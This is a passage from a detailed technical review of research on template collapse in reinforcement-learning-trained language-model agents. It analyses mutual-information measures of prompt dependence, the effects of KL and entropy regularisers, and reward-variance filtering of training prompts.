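Copying details from the prompt can make the score misleadingly high. In Countdown, the agent has to reach a target using each given number at most once. With the numbers 1, 5, 6 and 7 and a target of 24, useful reasoning would be "5 − 1 is 4, and 6 × 4 is 24." A policy could instead write "I have 1, 5, 6 and 7 and need 24, so I will try combinations until one works." This is a template with the blanks filled in, but it is enough to identify the prompt almost perfectly. The student's memorised essay would also score high if it named the question.

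Repetition can have the same effect in tasks with several turns, because X contains the agent's whole context, including its own earlier reasoning. If the agent repeats a phrase from its previous turn, that phrase is much more likely after its own history than after another agent's, even if it has nothing to do with the board. The first-turn variants avoid this problem, but the variant that correlated best with success draws its samples from all turns.

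The per-token estimate can make a policy appear to have become more dependent on the prompt when it has only started writing less. The true prompt is one of the P prompts in the mixture, so the total difference for a piece of reasoning cannot exceed log P, or 2.08 nats for eight prompts. With eight prompts, a 400-token text that identifies its prompt perfectly scores 0.005 nats per token, and a 100-token text that does the same scores 0.021.

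The score can also be low when nothing is wrong. The same plan, and so the same reasoning, may be right for two different boards, and retrieval is harder when the problems in a batch are similar. Because Z excludes the agent's moves, the score also doesn't capture dependence on the prompt that appears only in those moves.

### The experiments

The main runs train Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 iterations of 128 attempts (trajectories) each. Wang and colleagues compare the algorithms PPO, GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Other runs use Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 3-billion-parameter model that also accepts images. One comparison on Sokoban includes a 14-billion-parameter model.

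The seven environments are Sokoban, Countdown, FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid without falling into a hole), MetaMathQA (mathematics questions), SearchQA (questions that require searching), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and DeepCoder (programming problems). In Sokoban and FrozenLake, an attempt lasts up to five turns of two moves each. The researchers measure success on 512 validation prompts per environment.

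Without any remedy, retrieval accuracy fell early in training, well before task success did, while the entropy of the reasoning stayed high. A drop in retrieval accuracy could therefore serve as an early warning. Checking whether the output followed the required format was simpler but did not help, because some runs had almost perfect formatting and low retrieval accuracy. When Wang and colleagues made the environment more random, entropy rose, the estimate of input dependence fell steadily, and the agents earned less reward.

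The paper describes template collapse as invisible to entropy, but its training curves partly contradict this. According to their caption, entropy spikes in the run without a remedy. A developer who watches only for a fall in entropy would miss the problem, but might catch it by also treating a sudden rise as a warning.

The collapse was also far from complete. In one Sokoban run without a remedy, retrieval accuracy was 54 per cent when success peaked. If each piece of reasoning either identifies its prompt with certainty or is pure template, in which case retrieval is a guess, this accuracy means that about half of the reasoning is template, whether the batch has eight prompts or 64. Wang and colleagues prove that if a policy uses a shared template a fraction α of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its mutual information is at most 1 − α times the original.

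It is not always clear how many candidate prompts were used to calculate each reported accuracy. One plot tracks how often the true prompt is among the eight most likely, and Wang and colleagues report that this share also fell. With only eight candidates, the share would always be 100 per cent, so the plot must use more, perhaps because different turns provide different contexts.

### How well the score predicts success

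Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the entropy bonus, the strength of the KL penalty and the selection of training prompts, then compared each measure with task success across the runs. The best variant of the mutual information measure, a z-score over all turns, had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. They conclude that entropy's correlation with success has the wrong sign and that mutual information is the better monitor.

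A correlation of 0.39 is modest. Squaring it shows that the score is associated with about 15 per cent of the variation in the success ranking, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for entropy. This correlation is also the highest among several variants, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate the relationship. With fewer than about 26 independent runs, a correlation of this size would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because learning to solve puzzles may lead an agent to start writing about their details.

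Results were less favourable in a separate set of Sokoban runs, in which Wang and colleagues changed the rule for choosing which prompts to train on at each step. The table shows some of the results, with retrieval accuracy and entropy measured at the step where success peaked. "Collapsed" means that success fell below 1 per cent at some point in training.

| Rule for choosing prompts | Peak success | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy | Collapsed |
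|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use all prompts | 17% | 54% | 2.76 | Yes |
| Highest reward variance, up to 90% of the total | 38% | 84% | 1.64 | No |
| Highest reward variance, half of the prompts | 44% | 89% | 1.47 | No |
| Reward variance at least 20% of the batch maximum (min-p) | 45% | 36% | 3.01 | No |
| By response length | 16% | 91% | 1.65 | Yes |

The run that chose prompts by length had the highest retrieval accuracy and the lowest success rate, while the min-p run had the lowest retrieval accuracy and the highest success rate. Two runs with almost the same success rate, 44 and 45 per cent, had retrieval accuracies of 89 and 36 per cent.

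Across the full set of 12 distinct runs, the rank correlation with success is −0.16 for retrieval accuracy and −0.04 for entropy. Neither is clearly different from zero, so in these runs neither measure predicted which model would do best. Runs with higher entropy tended to have lower retrieval accuracy (a correlation of −0.66), meaning that their reasoning depended less on the prompt. This again suggests that entropy gives some indication of the problem.

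These runs do not refute the claim about early warning, because that claim concerns changes within a run over time, while the table compares different runs at their peaks. The table also uses retrieval accuracy, not the z-score that correlated best. The success figures are noisy, too. Three baselines for the 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, all without a selection rule and with the same batch layout, peaked at 12.9, 15.6 and 17 per cent. The gap between 36 and 89 per cent retrieval accuracy is still large enough to matter, and it shows that a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. A fall in the score during training seems to me a good reason to compare samples from several prompts, but a weak reason on its own to stop a run.

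### Shorter reasoning as a symptom

Wang and colleagues' second sign of template collapse is that reasoning becomes shorter during training. They report that response length fell for all of the several agents they plotted, including ones that control a simulated robot, navigate, draw vector graphics and answer spatial questions. They interpret the decline as agents settling on short, reusable formulas.

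In one of these plots, responses also got shorter in a Sokoban run that used the remedy meant to keep reasoning dependent on the prompt, so a drop in length does not distinguish a collapsed run from a healthier one.

An agent may also write less because it has become more efficient. The model in *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* became more efficient in this way, with little or no loss of accuracy. A trained agent has less need to list moves it has learned to avoid.

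A third possibility is that the agent stops relying on written reasoning. In *RAGEN*, an earlier project on training agents, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warned that agents may take shortcuts that bypass reasoning if the reward is not carefully designed. A reward that depends only on the agent's moves does not encourage reasoning that the agent does not need. A developer could distinguish these cases by measuring success and retrieval accuracy alongside length. An agent that reasons efficiently should keep both success and retrieval accuracy high, while one that bypasses reasoning could still succeed but lose retrieval accuracy.

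### Input dependence is not faithfulness

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the actual basis of the agent's decision. Wang and colleagues treat faithfulness as related to but different from input dependence, which is only whether the reasoning changes with the prompt.

Reasoning can depend on the prompt without being faithful, or be faithful without depending on the prompt. For example, an agent might describe each Sokoban board accurately and explain why it should push the box right, but choose its moves without using that reasoning. Each board could be identified from this reasoning, so retrieval accuracy would be high. Another agent might always write "I will go left first" and always go left because of that plan. Its policy would be bad but its reasoning would be faithful, and retrieval accuracy would be at chance because the reasoning is the same for every board.

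Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as changing the reasoning while keeping the board the same and checking whether the moves change. The cross-scoring procedure does not use the moves, so it cannot test faithfulness.

The distinction may also help explain the modest correlation with success. A language model still has the whole prompt in its context when it writes its moves, so it can use the board directly even after generic reasoning. The second turn of the Sokoban trace may be an example, although the successful moves could have been luck. Template collapse should reduce success most when the agent needs to work something out in writing before it acts, such as a long sequence of pushes. On easier problems, the reasoning may stop depending on the prompt with little effect on success.

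### How far the findings extend

All the tables that report input dependence come from Sokoban with a 3-billion-parameter model. For larger models and most other tasks, Wang and colleagues report success rates or response lengths, which do not measure whether the reasoning still depends on the prompt. The published measurements therefore do not fully support their statement that template collapse occurs across all training configurations.

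Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Accumulate Knowledge with Mutual Information*, studied a similar problem outside reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short notes from agents' past attempts, which a second, frozen model used as advice. They argue that rewarding only task success can favour general advice that repeats other notes. Their method gives extra credit to tokens whose probability would have been different given a different set of past attempts, and also rewards notes that add something new to the existing collection.

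Success on household tasks reached 54.0 per cent, 16.9 percentage points higher than with GRPO and the success reward alone. This fits the idea that rewarding success does not by itself keep text specific to its source. But the result does not replicate template collapse, and because the comparison adds both rewards at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. The token credit could also reward copied details, as the cross-scoring procedure does.

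Single-turn problems with verifiable answers may be less vulnerable. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO and no remedy on Countdown and MetaMathQA, with one turn per attempt. Its success rate peaked at 97.9 per cent on Countdown and 92.6 per cent on MetaMathQA. Peak figures can hide a later decline, but the model learned these tasks regardless of what happened to its reasoning. If a model works out its answer in writing, a long mathematical solution also has to use the numbers in the problem, which limits how generic the text can become.

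A direct test on larger models and longer reasoning would not require new training. A developer could use saved checkpoints from an existing run to sample responses to a fixed set of problems, then score each response under every prompt, masking names and numbers so that copied details do not count.

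## When do regularisers preserve dependence on the prompt, and when do they erode it?

An entropy bonus pulls the responses to every prompt towards the same uniform distribution, whereas a KL penalty pulls the responses to each prompt towards what the reference model would write for that prompt. A KL penalty can therefore protect dependence on the prompt, provided that the reference model's own responses depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues treat the two terms together when they attribute template collapse partly to the regularisers, which they think dominate the update when rewards carry little signal.

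### The direction of each pull

The main text of *RAGEN-2* calls the KL penalty and the entropy bonus "input-agnostic". An appendix instead calls them "reward-agnostic", because neither term uses differences in reward to determine which responses to reinforce. The second label is more accurate, because the KL penalty for prompt x contains π₀(·|x), which changes with x. Only the entropy bonus has the same target for every prompt.

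The difference matters most when the rewards don't distinguish between responses. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts and four possible texts, a, b, c and d. For prompt 1, the reference model produces text a 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. For prompt 2, it produces text c 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Its input dependence is 0.37 bits, out of a possible 1 bit.

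The table shows the optimal policy under three mixes of the regularisers, with the coefficients in each mix adding up to 1. In the "equal rewards" columns, every response earns the same reward. In the last column, response a earns 1 on prompt 1, response c earns 1 on prompt 2, and everything else earns 0.

| Regularisers | Share of the favoured text, equal rewards | Input dependence, equal rewards | Input dependence, favoured text earns 1 |
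|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone (β = 1) | 70% | 0.37 bits | 0.65 bits |
| Both (α = β = 0.5) | 47% | 0.10 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Entropy bonus alone (α = 1) | 25% | 0 | 0.10 bits |

Suppose training has already collapsed, so that the policy produces all four texts equally often for both prompts. With no signal from the rewards, a KL penalty would raise the probability of a on prompt 1 and of c on prompt 2, restoring the 0.37 bits. An entropy bonus would not change the policy, because a uniform policy already has the highest possible entropy.

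These coefficients are far larger than the ones developers use. But when all rewards for a prompt are equal, the optimum depends only on the ratio of α to β, so smaller coefficients in the same ratio lead to the same optimum, only more slowly. A model trained with a KL penalty can therefore still lose most of its dependence on the input for such prompts if the entropy bonus is as strong as the penalty.

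The last column shows that the KL penalty can reduce dependence on the prompt. Without either regulariser, the best policy always answers prompt 1 with a and prompt 2 with c, and its input dependence is 1 bit. A KL penalty with β = 1 limits it to 0.65 bits, because the reference model distinguishes the prompts less sharply than the task requires. With β = 0.1, the limit is almost 1 bit.

### When added randomness hides the prompt

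Input dependence is total diversity minus within-prompt diversity, so during training it changes by

ΔI(X;Z) = ΔH(Z) − ΔH(Z|X)

An entropy bonus rewards higher H(Z|X), the entropy of responses given the prompt. It can also raise H(Z), the entropy of responses pooled over all prompts, and the size of that rise determines whether the bonus erodes dependence on the prompt.

Start with the policy that always gives a to prompt 1 and c to prompt 2. Now replace half of its responses with a uniform draw from the four texts. On prompt 1, a has a probability of 62.5 per cent and the other three texts 12.5 per cent each. In bits, the quantities change as follows:

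| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt diversity, H(Z\|X) | 0 | 1.55 | +1.55 |
| Total diversity, H(Z) | 1 | 1.81 | +0.81 |
| Input dependence, I(X;Z) | 1 | 0.26 | −0.74 |

An entropy bonus can produce this same mixture. If the right text earns a reward of 1 and there is no KL penalty, the optimum with a bonus coefficient of α ≈ 0.62 makes the right text five times as likely as each of the others, which gives the same 62.5 per cent. At α = 0.2, input dependence would still be 0.93 bits, so how much of it is lost depends heavily on the coefficient relative to the reward.

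The example is a case of the limit that Wang and colleagues prove for shared templates, the template-mixing lemma. If a share m of the responses comes from a template distribution q, the new mutual information satisfies

I_m ≤ (1 − m) · I

The proof uses the fact that mutual information is the average KL divergence between the distribution of responses to one prompt and the distribution pooled over all prompts. Mixing replaces both distributions with blends that contain the same share, m, of q. KL divergence is jointly convex and the divergence of q from itself is zero, so the divergence between the blends is at most (1 − m) times the original divergence.

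In the example, m is one half, so the lemma guarantees that input dependence falls to 0.5 bits or less. It falls further because the template contains a and c, so a reader who sees a can no longer be sure it came from prompt 1. If the template contained only b and d, the responses a and c would still identify their prompts, and input dependence would be exactly 0.5 bits.

The lemma applies only when the added randomness is the same for every prompt, which an entropy bonus does not require. One policy might give a or b to prompt 1 and c or d to prompt 2, while another gives a or c to both prompts. Both have one bit more within-prompt diversity than the original policy, so they receive the same bonus, but the first keeps the original's input dependence and the second has none.

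Wang and colleagues argue that an entropy bonus could still plausibly weaken dependence on the prompt, because it acts directly on the responses to each prompt and does not encourage them to differ between prompts. Their argument is stronger because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Making the same generic phrases more likely may raise entropy on many prompts at once, while offering prompt-specific alternatives requires the model to have learned something about each prompt.

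Still, an entropy bonus can raise input dependence if it amplifies rare responses that are specific to their prompts. Suppose that the reference model gives response a to both prompts 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise gives b to prompt 1 and c to prompt 2. Only b and c identify the prompt, so input dependence is 0.1 bits. With equal rewards and α = β, the optimum takes the square root of each reference probability and rescales. The shares of b and c rise from 10 to 25 per cent, and input dependence rises to 0.25 bits, because H(Z) increases by 0.49 bits and H(Z|X) by only 0.34.

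The four-text example also exaggerates the likely loss in long responses, where one random choice does not change the whole response. Suppose there are two prompts, and each word in a response independently points to the right one with probability 5/6 and to the other with probability 1/6. A one-word response has 0.65 bits of within-prompt diversity and 0.35 bits of input dependence, while a ten-word response has 6.5 bits and 0.97 bits, respectively. The longer response is much more random, but a reader can almost always tell which prompt it came from.

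Randomness in wording therefore threatens dependence on the prompt less than randomness in the choice of a plan does. If the first sentence commits the response to a generic plan and every later sentence follows that plan, a single random choice can remove the prompt's influence on the whole text.

### What closeness to the reference model guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that a policy close to the reference model has similar input dependence. They conclude that strong KL constraints preserve this dependence but do not necessarily increase it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim in their main text that the KL penalty directly suppresses differences between prompts.

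The theorem assumes that the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model is at most ε on every prompt. It has four steps:

1. Combine prompts and responses into one joint distribution for the policy and one for the reference model. The divergence between the two is the average divergence over prompts, so it is also at most ε.
2. Apply Pinsker's inequality, which limits how differently the two distributions can treat any event. The largest difference in probability is at most δ = √(ε/2).
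3. Apply the Fannes–Audenaert inequality, which limits how far entropy can change when probabilities change by at most δ. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes.
4. Write mutual information as H(X) + H(Z) − H(X,Z), and add the limits for the last two terms. H(X) doesn't change, because both models face the same prompts.

The result is

|I − I₀| ≤ 2 · [ δ · log(|X| · |Z| − 1) + h(δ) ]

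I₀ is the reference model's input dependence, |X| is the number of prompts, |Z| is the number of possible texts, and h(δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ.

For language models, |Z| is so large that this bound is uninformative. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the logarithm of the number of 100-token texts is about 1,192 nats. Mutual information with eight equally likely prompts cannot exceed 2.08 nats, so the bound allows changes hundreds of times larger than any that could occur. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe the theorem as a qualitative guarantee.

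A better bound comes from writing mutual information as H(X) − H(X|Z), where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the prompt that remains after reading the response. Training can change only H(X|Z), which lies between zero and log |X| however many possible responses there are.

To bound its change, take each pair of prompt and response, keep the larger of its two probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and divide by 1 + δ so that the total is 1. (Here δ is the exact largest difference in probability between the two joint distributions.) The resulting distribution is a mixture that contains the policy's distribution with weight 1/(1 + δ). It is also a mixture that contains the reference model's distribution with the same weight. The conditional entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average over its parts, and exceeds that average by at most the entropy of the weights. Applying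 the lower limit to one mixture and the upper limit to the other gives

|I − I₀| ≤ δ · log |X| + (1 + δ) · h( δ/(1 + δ) )

Pinsker's inequality again lets us replace δ with √(ε/2), where ε can be the average divergence over prompts. The table compares the two bounds, in nats, for eight prompts and 100-token responses. A bound above 2.08 (ln 8) is uninformative.

| Divergence per response, ε | Bound that counts texts | Bound that counts only prompts |
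|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 17 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 169 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 535 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1,195 | 1.99 |

So the second bound is much tighter at small divergences, but it too becomes vacuous at about 0.55 nats per response. A policy that diverges by 0.05 nats per token reaches this point after 11 tokens, and most RL runs on long reasoning will end far beyond it.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the penalised optimum diverges from the reference model on a prompt by at most log(1/p), where p is the reference model's success rate. The optimum therefore stays within 0.55 nats when the reference model succeeds more than about 58 per cent of the time. The guarantee covers problems that the model could mostly solve before training, but training may still move the policy further from the reference model than the optimum is.

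A large divergence doesn't imply that dependence on the prompt has changed, because a policy could adopt a new style that is just as specific to each prompt. For template collapse, a more useful quantity is the smallest divergence at which a policy can ignore the prompt completely. The policy that achieves this minimum gives each text a probability proportional to the geometric mean of its reference probabilities across the prompts. In the example where the reference model favours a on prompt 1 and c on prompt 2, this policy gives a and c 36 per cent each and b and d 14 per cent each, and its divergence is 0.32 nats.

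The penalty for complete collapse is therefore 0.32β, or about 0.0003 points of reward at β = 0.001. This discourages collapse, but a tiny advantage in reward for generic text would outweigh it. Longer responses have more protection. If the reference model made ten such choices independently, complete collapse would produce a KL divergence of 3.2 nats. If the reference model could never produce the same text for both prompts, the penalty for complete collapse would be infinite.

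### References that ignore the prompt

The KL penalty does erode input dependence if its reference distribution is the same for every prompt. Call this distribution q, and let p be the policy's pooled distribution over all prompts. The logarithm of π(z|x)/q(z) splits into the logarithm of π(z|x)/p(z) and that of p(z)/q(z). Averaging over prompts and responses gives

average KL(π(·|x) ‖ q) = I(X;Z) + KL(p ‖ q)

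The first term on the right is input dependence, so the KL penalty penalises it with the full coefficient β. The second term penalises the policy when its pooled distribution differs from q.

An entropy bonus is the special case in which q is uniform, because a KL penalty towards a uniform policy equals an entropy bonus up to a constant (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019, *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*). With two equally likely prompts and four possible texts, a policy that splits evenly between a and b for prompt 1 and between c and d for prompt 2 has an average divergence of 1 bit from uniform, all of it from dependence on the prompt. A policy that splits evenly between a and b for both prompts also has a divergence of 1 bit, all of it from its narrow pooled distribution. An entropy bonus therefore gives both policies the same bonus. It penalises dependence on the prompt,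 but it also rewards the total diversity that prompt-specific responses create.

Galashov and colleagues wanted such a penalty. They trained simulated bodies and agents in visual mazes, where much of good behaviour is the same whatever the goal. A humanoid has to walk wherever it is going, and an agent in a maze mostly moves forward. Their reference, which they call a default policy, learns during training but doesn't receive some of the agent's information, such as the goal. Training alternates between fitting the default policy to the agent's recent behaviour and improving the agent's reward while penalising its divergence from the default policy.

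The best default policy is the agent's average behaviour over all situations that give the default policy the same input. The penalty then equals the mutual information between the agent's action and the information hidden from the default policy, given that input. For any other default policy, the penalty is an upper bound on that mutual information. Galashov and colleagues report that learning such a default policy made training significantly faster on some tasks. Penalising dependence on the input can thus help when different inputs call for similar behaviour, but reasoning about a particular puzzle usually needs responses that depend on its details.

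In other work, the reference does not depend on the input at all. *A space of goals* (2021) gives an objective that subtracts a multiple of log[π(a|s)/ρ(a)] from the reward, where s is the state, a is the action and ρ is a distribution over actions that adapts during training. The paper presents ρ as a replacement for the uniform distribution, because high-entropy policies spread probability equally over all actions, which limits exploration.

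In the four-text example, a policy trained with a plain entropy bonus and a coefficient of 0.62 produces the right text 62.5 per cent of the time and has an input dependence of 0.26 bits. If the bonus is replaced by a penalty with an adaptive reference, the reference's probabilities for b and d, which are wrong for both prompts, soon fall towards zero. The policy is then right 83 per cent of the time, with an input dependence of 0.35 bits. Although this penalty penalises only dependence, it preserves more dependence than the bonus because it doesn't reward the policy for producing useless texts.

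*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) reports that its method earned more reward than soft actor-critic, a standard entropy-bonus algorithm, on Ant, a simulated walking robot. The comparison does not measure input dependence, but it fits the view that a uniform target wastes probability.

In ordinary RL for language models, the reference model reads the same prompt as the policy, so the penalty on prompt dependence does not apply automatically. It can still arise in at least three ways.

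The reference model may write much the same reasoning for every prompt. For example, a small model that has never played Sokoban might begin with the same general remarks about boxes and walls on every board. The KL penalty would then penalise the model for moving towards reasoning about the particular board, which is what training should teach it to do.

The reference model may also respond to only part of the prompt. For example, it might write different text for a Sokoban board than for an arithmetic puzzle, but the same text for all Sokoban boards. The result of Galashov and colleagues implies that the penalty would then penalise dependence on the board but not on the kind of puzzle. Measuring input dependence over a mixture of tasks could miss the lost dependence on the board, because the reasoning would still reveal the task.

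A developer may reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy. If the policy's reasoning has already stopped depending on the prompt, the KL penalty will then discourage that dependence from returning, whereas with the old reference model it would have helped restore it. It is therefore worth checking the estimate of input dependence before a reset.

### What happened when researchers varied the coefficients

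Wang and colleagues varied the entropy coefficient in one series of runs and the KL coefficient in another. They report in their main text that both coefficients affected within-prompt entropy more than they affected estimated input dependence. Tuning them rarely produced a model with both high input dependence and clearly better performance. Too strong an entropy bonus made training unstable, while the KL penalty mainly kept the policy near the reference model.

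Results in an appendix to the same paper are more favourable. Several other estimates of input dependence fell sharply during training in the baseline run, which used all prompts and none of the interventions, but stayed stable in a run with an entropy bonus and in a run with a KL penalty. In the matching plot in *RAGEN-v2*, an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Gui and colleagues give the coefficients as 0.003 for the entropy bonus and 0.0003 for the KL penalty.

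The two accounts are compatible for the KL penalty. The penalty pulls each prompt's responses towards the reference model, so it should prevent a decline in dependence on the prompt, but there is no reason to expect it to raise dependence above the reference model's level. The summarisation experiment also fits this pattern, because variety on the embedding measure fell within posts but not between them.

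The timing of the measurements may explain more of the tension. The plot of the coefficient sweeps joins two checkpoints per run. Its caption gives these as steps 10 and 400, but the legend in the earlier version labels them "start" and "peak". If the second checkpoint is where performance peaked, the plot would miss any later decline, and a regulariser that prevented a late collapse would appear to have little effect.

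The entropy result is harder to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. If the baseline used the usual entropy coefficient of 0.001, the run with a bonus three times as strong preserved input dependence better, whereas one would expect the opposite if the bonus were the main cause of the erosion. Entropy also spiked in the baseline run, so the collapse may have been part of a wider instability that either regulariser could reduce. In that case, the bonus would help early in training even though the policy it ultimately favours does not depend on the prompt.

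A run with both coefficients at zero would test the mechanism more directly. If input dependence still fell, the regularisers could not be necessary for the collapse. In *RAGEN-v2*, the colour scale for each coefficient's sweep runs from 0 to 0.1, so each series seems to include a run at or near zero. But the plot doesn't give the value of the other coefficient, and the settings in both versions of the paper don't list the usual KL coefficient, so it is unclear whether any run had neither regulariser.

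There is some reason to expect dependence on the prompt to decline even without regularisers. Updates estimated from a few samples contain random errors. Wang and colleagues prove that under purely random updates, the average squared distance of the weights from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates, so the typical distance after 400 updates is 20 times that after one. This drift does not favour templates, but it could damage the features that connect reasoning to the prompt, and the reward would not repair them on prompts where all attempts score alike. A KL penalty would oppose this drift.

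The sizes of the gradients also make it uncertain that regularisers drove the collapse. In *RAGEN-v2*, the plot axis for the regularisers' gradient ends at 0.1, while the axis for the task gradient runs to 24 under PPO. A small gradient can still matter if it always points in the same direction while larger random errors cancel. Deciding between these explanations would take four otherwise identical runs, with no regulariser, only the KL penalty, only the entropy bonus, and both, measured on a fixed set of prompts until well after performance peaks.

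### Conditions for preservation and erosion

The table combines the derived results with the limited experimental evidence. "Silent rewards" means that all responses to a prompt earn the same reward.

| Condition | Regulariser | Effect on input dependence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent rewards, and a reference model that responds to the prompt | KL penalty | Pulls it back towards the reference model's level | Exact at the optimum; consistent with the appendix runs of Wang and colleagues |
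| A task that needs more dependence than the reference model has | KL penalty | Limits the increase, though only slightly when β is small relative to the reward | Exact at the optimum in the four-text example |
| A reference model that writes the same reasoning for every prompt | KL penalty | Taxes it directly | Exact identity |
| A reference that ignores or cannot see part of the prompt | KL penalty | Discourages dependence on that part | Bound by Galashov and colleagues |
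| A reset of the reference model after template collapse | KL penalty | Opposes recovery | Follows from the identity; no direct test |
| Added randomness that is the same for every prompt | Entropy bonus | Reduces it at least in proportion to the share of template text | Template-mixing lemma |
| Added alternatives that are specific to each prompt | Entropy bonus | Can preserve or raise it | Four-text examples |
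| Silent rewards, with both terms in use | Both | Approaches zero as α becomes large relative to β | Exact at the optimum; no published test of the ratio in *RAGEN-2* |

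## What keeps reasoning tied to the prompt when regularisers do not?

When every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the regularisers can make up the whole update for that prompt. One remedy is to leave such prompts out of the update. Another is to add to the objective a term that rewards dependence on the prompt.

### Filtering by reward variance

Wang and colleagues call their remedy SNR-Aware Filtering, after the signal-to-noise ratio. The policy samples as usual, and the filter decides which prompts count in the update:

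1. Sample several attempts at each prompt and compute the variance of their rewards.
2. Rank the prompts from highest variance to lowest.
3. Go down the ranking, adding up the variances, and stop when the sum reaches a share ρ of the batch's total.
4. Update the policy on those prompts only. The others contribute no gradient from the rewards or from the regularisers.

The method uses variance because the task gradient cannot exceed a multiple of the rewards' standard deviation. The main runs set ρ to 0.9. Here is a batch of eight prompts with 16 attempts each, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The last column applies DAPO's rule, which drops a prompt only if its attempts are all right or all wrong.

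| Right answers out of 16 | Reward variance | Kept at ρ = 0.9 | Kept by DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.267 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 0.263 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.200 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0.063 | No | Yes |
| 0, 0, 16 and 16 (four prompts) | 0 | No | No |

The top three prompts account for 92 per cent of the variance, so filtering with a ρ of 0.9 removes more than half of this batch. In one Sokoban experiment, this setting kept an average of 3.2 of eight prompts. The filter also drops the prompt with a single right answer, although that answer is the batch's only evidence about how to solve the problem.

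Under Wang and colleagues' formula for the rule, at least one prompt always passes, however low its variance, because the threshold is a share of the batch's own total. This contradicts their statement that the rule can reject a whole batch when most prompts carry a weak signal.

### What filtering achieved

Filtering raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9 to 28.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B trained with PPO. The table gives the change in percentage points for six of the 11 variants that Wang and colleagues tested.

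| Variant | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 3 billion parameters | +16.0 | +10.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| DAPO, 3 billion | +5.1 | +2.1 | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| GRPO, 3 billion | +9.0 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| Dr. GRPO, 3 billion | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| PPO, 0.5 billion | +22.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| PPO, 7 billion | +4.9 | −0.6 | +11.7 | +0.3 |

Average success rose in all 11 variants. The paper gives GRPO's average gain as 3.7 points, but GRPO's four individual changes average about 2.4. Success rose in 30 of the 40 individual comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in eight. The largest fall was for GRPO on FrozenLake. With 512 validation prompts, a success rate near 70 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain even that fall, and many of the small gains.

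Sokoban accounts for more than half of the average gain in five of the nine variants tested on all four tasks. The largest gains on the other tasks came from the model that also accepts images. Its success rate on FrozenLake rose from 16.0 to 69.5 per cent with text input and from 19.5 to 79.0 per cent with images.

The size of the Sokoban gain is uncertain. What appears to be the same filtered setup peaked at 23.6, 28.9 and 38 per cent in different experiments in the paper, while the unfiltered runs peaked between 12.9 and 17 per cent.

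A simpler change, spreading the attempts over more prompts, also helped. Wang and colleagues kept the budget at 128 attempts and varied the number of prompts. Without filtering, success was 15.6 per cent with eight prompts and 16 attempts each, and 23.6 per cent with 128 prompts and one attempt each, the same as in the filtered run with eight prompts. With 32 prompts and four attempts each, filtering still raised success from 24.2 to 27.4 per cent. It also shortened each training step by 26 to 41 per cent, because fewer attempts entered the gradient computation.

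### Training on one quarter of the prompts

To test whether reward variance affects learning, Wang and colleagues sorted the prompts by variance, split them into quarters and trained a separate model on each. They again used Sokoban and the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Quarter | Reported variance | Success | Input-dependence proxy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
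| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

They describe both success and the proxy as falling steadily, but only the proxy does. Nearly all of the fall in success comes between the second and third quarters, and success is slightly higher in the lowest quarter than in the third. The size of the rewards explains this pattern. Solving a puzzle with one box adds about 11 points, so a single success among 16 attempts would produce a variance of about 7.6. In the lower two quarters, the attempts at each prompt must almost always have all succeeded or all failed.

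(The reported values look like standard deviations. An even split between success and failure would give a variance of about 32 and a standard deviation of about 5.7, close to the top of the highest quarter. The ranking is the same either way, but a filter that adds up standard deviations keeps more prompts. In the example with eight prompts, it would keep the one with a single right answer.)

This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose what each model trained on. But prompts with different variances also differ in difficulty, so the experiment doesn't isolate variance as the cause. The proxy is also surprisingly high, at 0.73, after training on the lowest-variance quarter of prompts, where the regularisers should have dominated. If the proxy is retrieval accuracy among eight prompts, chance would be 0.125.

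Another run is harder to reconcile with the theory. A model trained only on the lower-variance half of each batch peaked at 29 per cent, well below the 44 per cent from the higher-variance half but above the 17 per cent from training on all prompts, and it did not collapse. If low-variance prompts mainly harm training, using them alone should have given a worse result than using all prompts. The difference may be due to chance, since the Sokoban runs vary so much.

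The evidence for using variance as the criterion is stronger. The four runs that filtered prompts by total reward, entropy, the variance of entropy or response length peaked between 16 and 24 per cent. All four collapsed at some point, while none of the runs that kept the highest-variance prompts collapsed.

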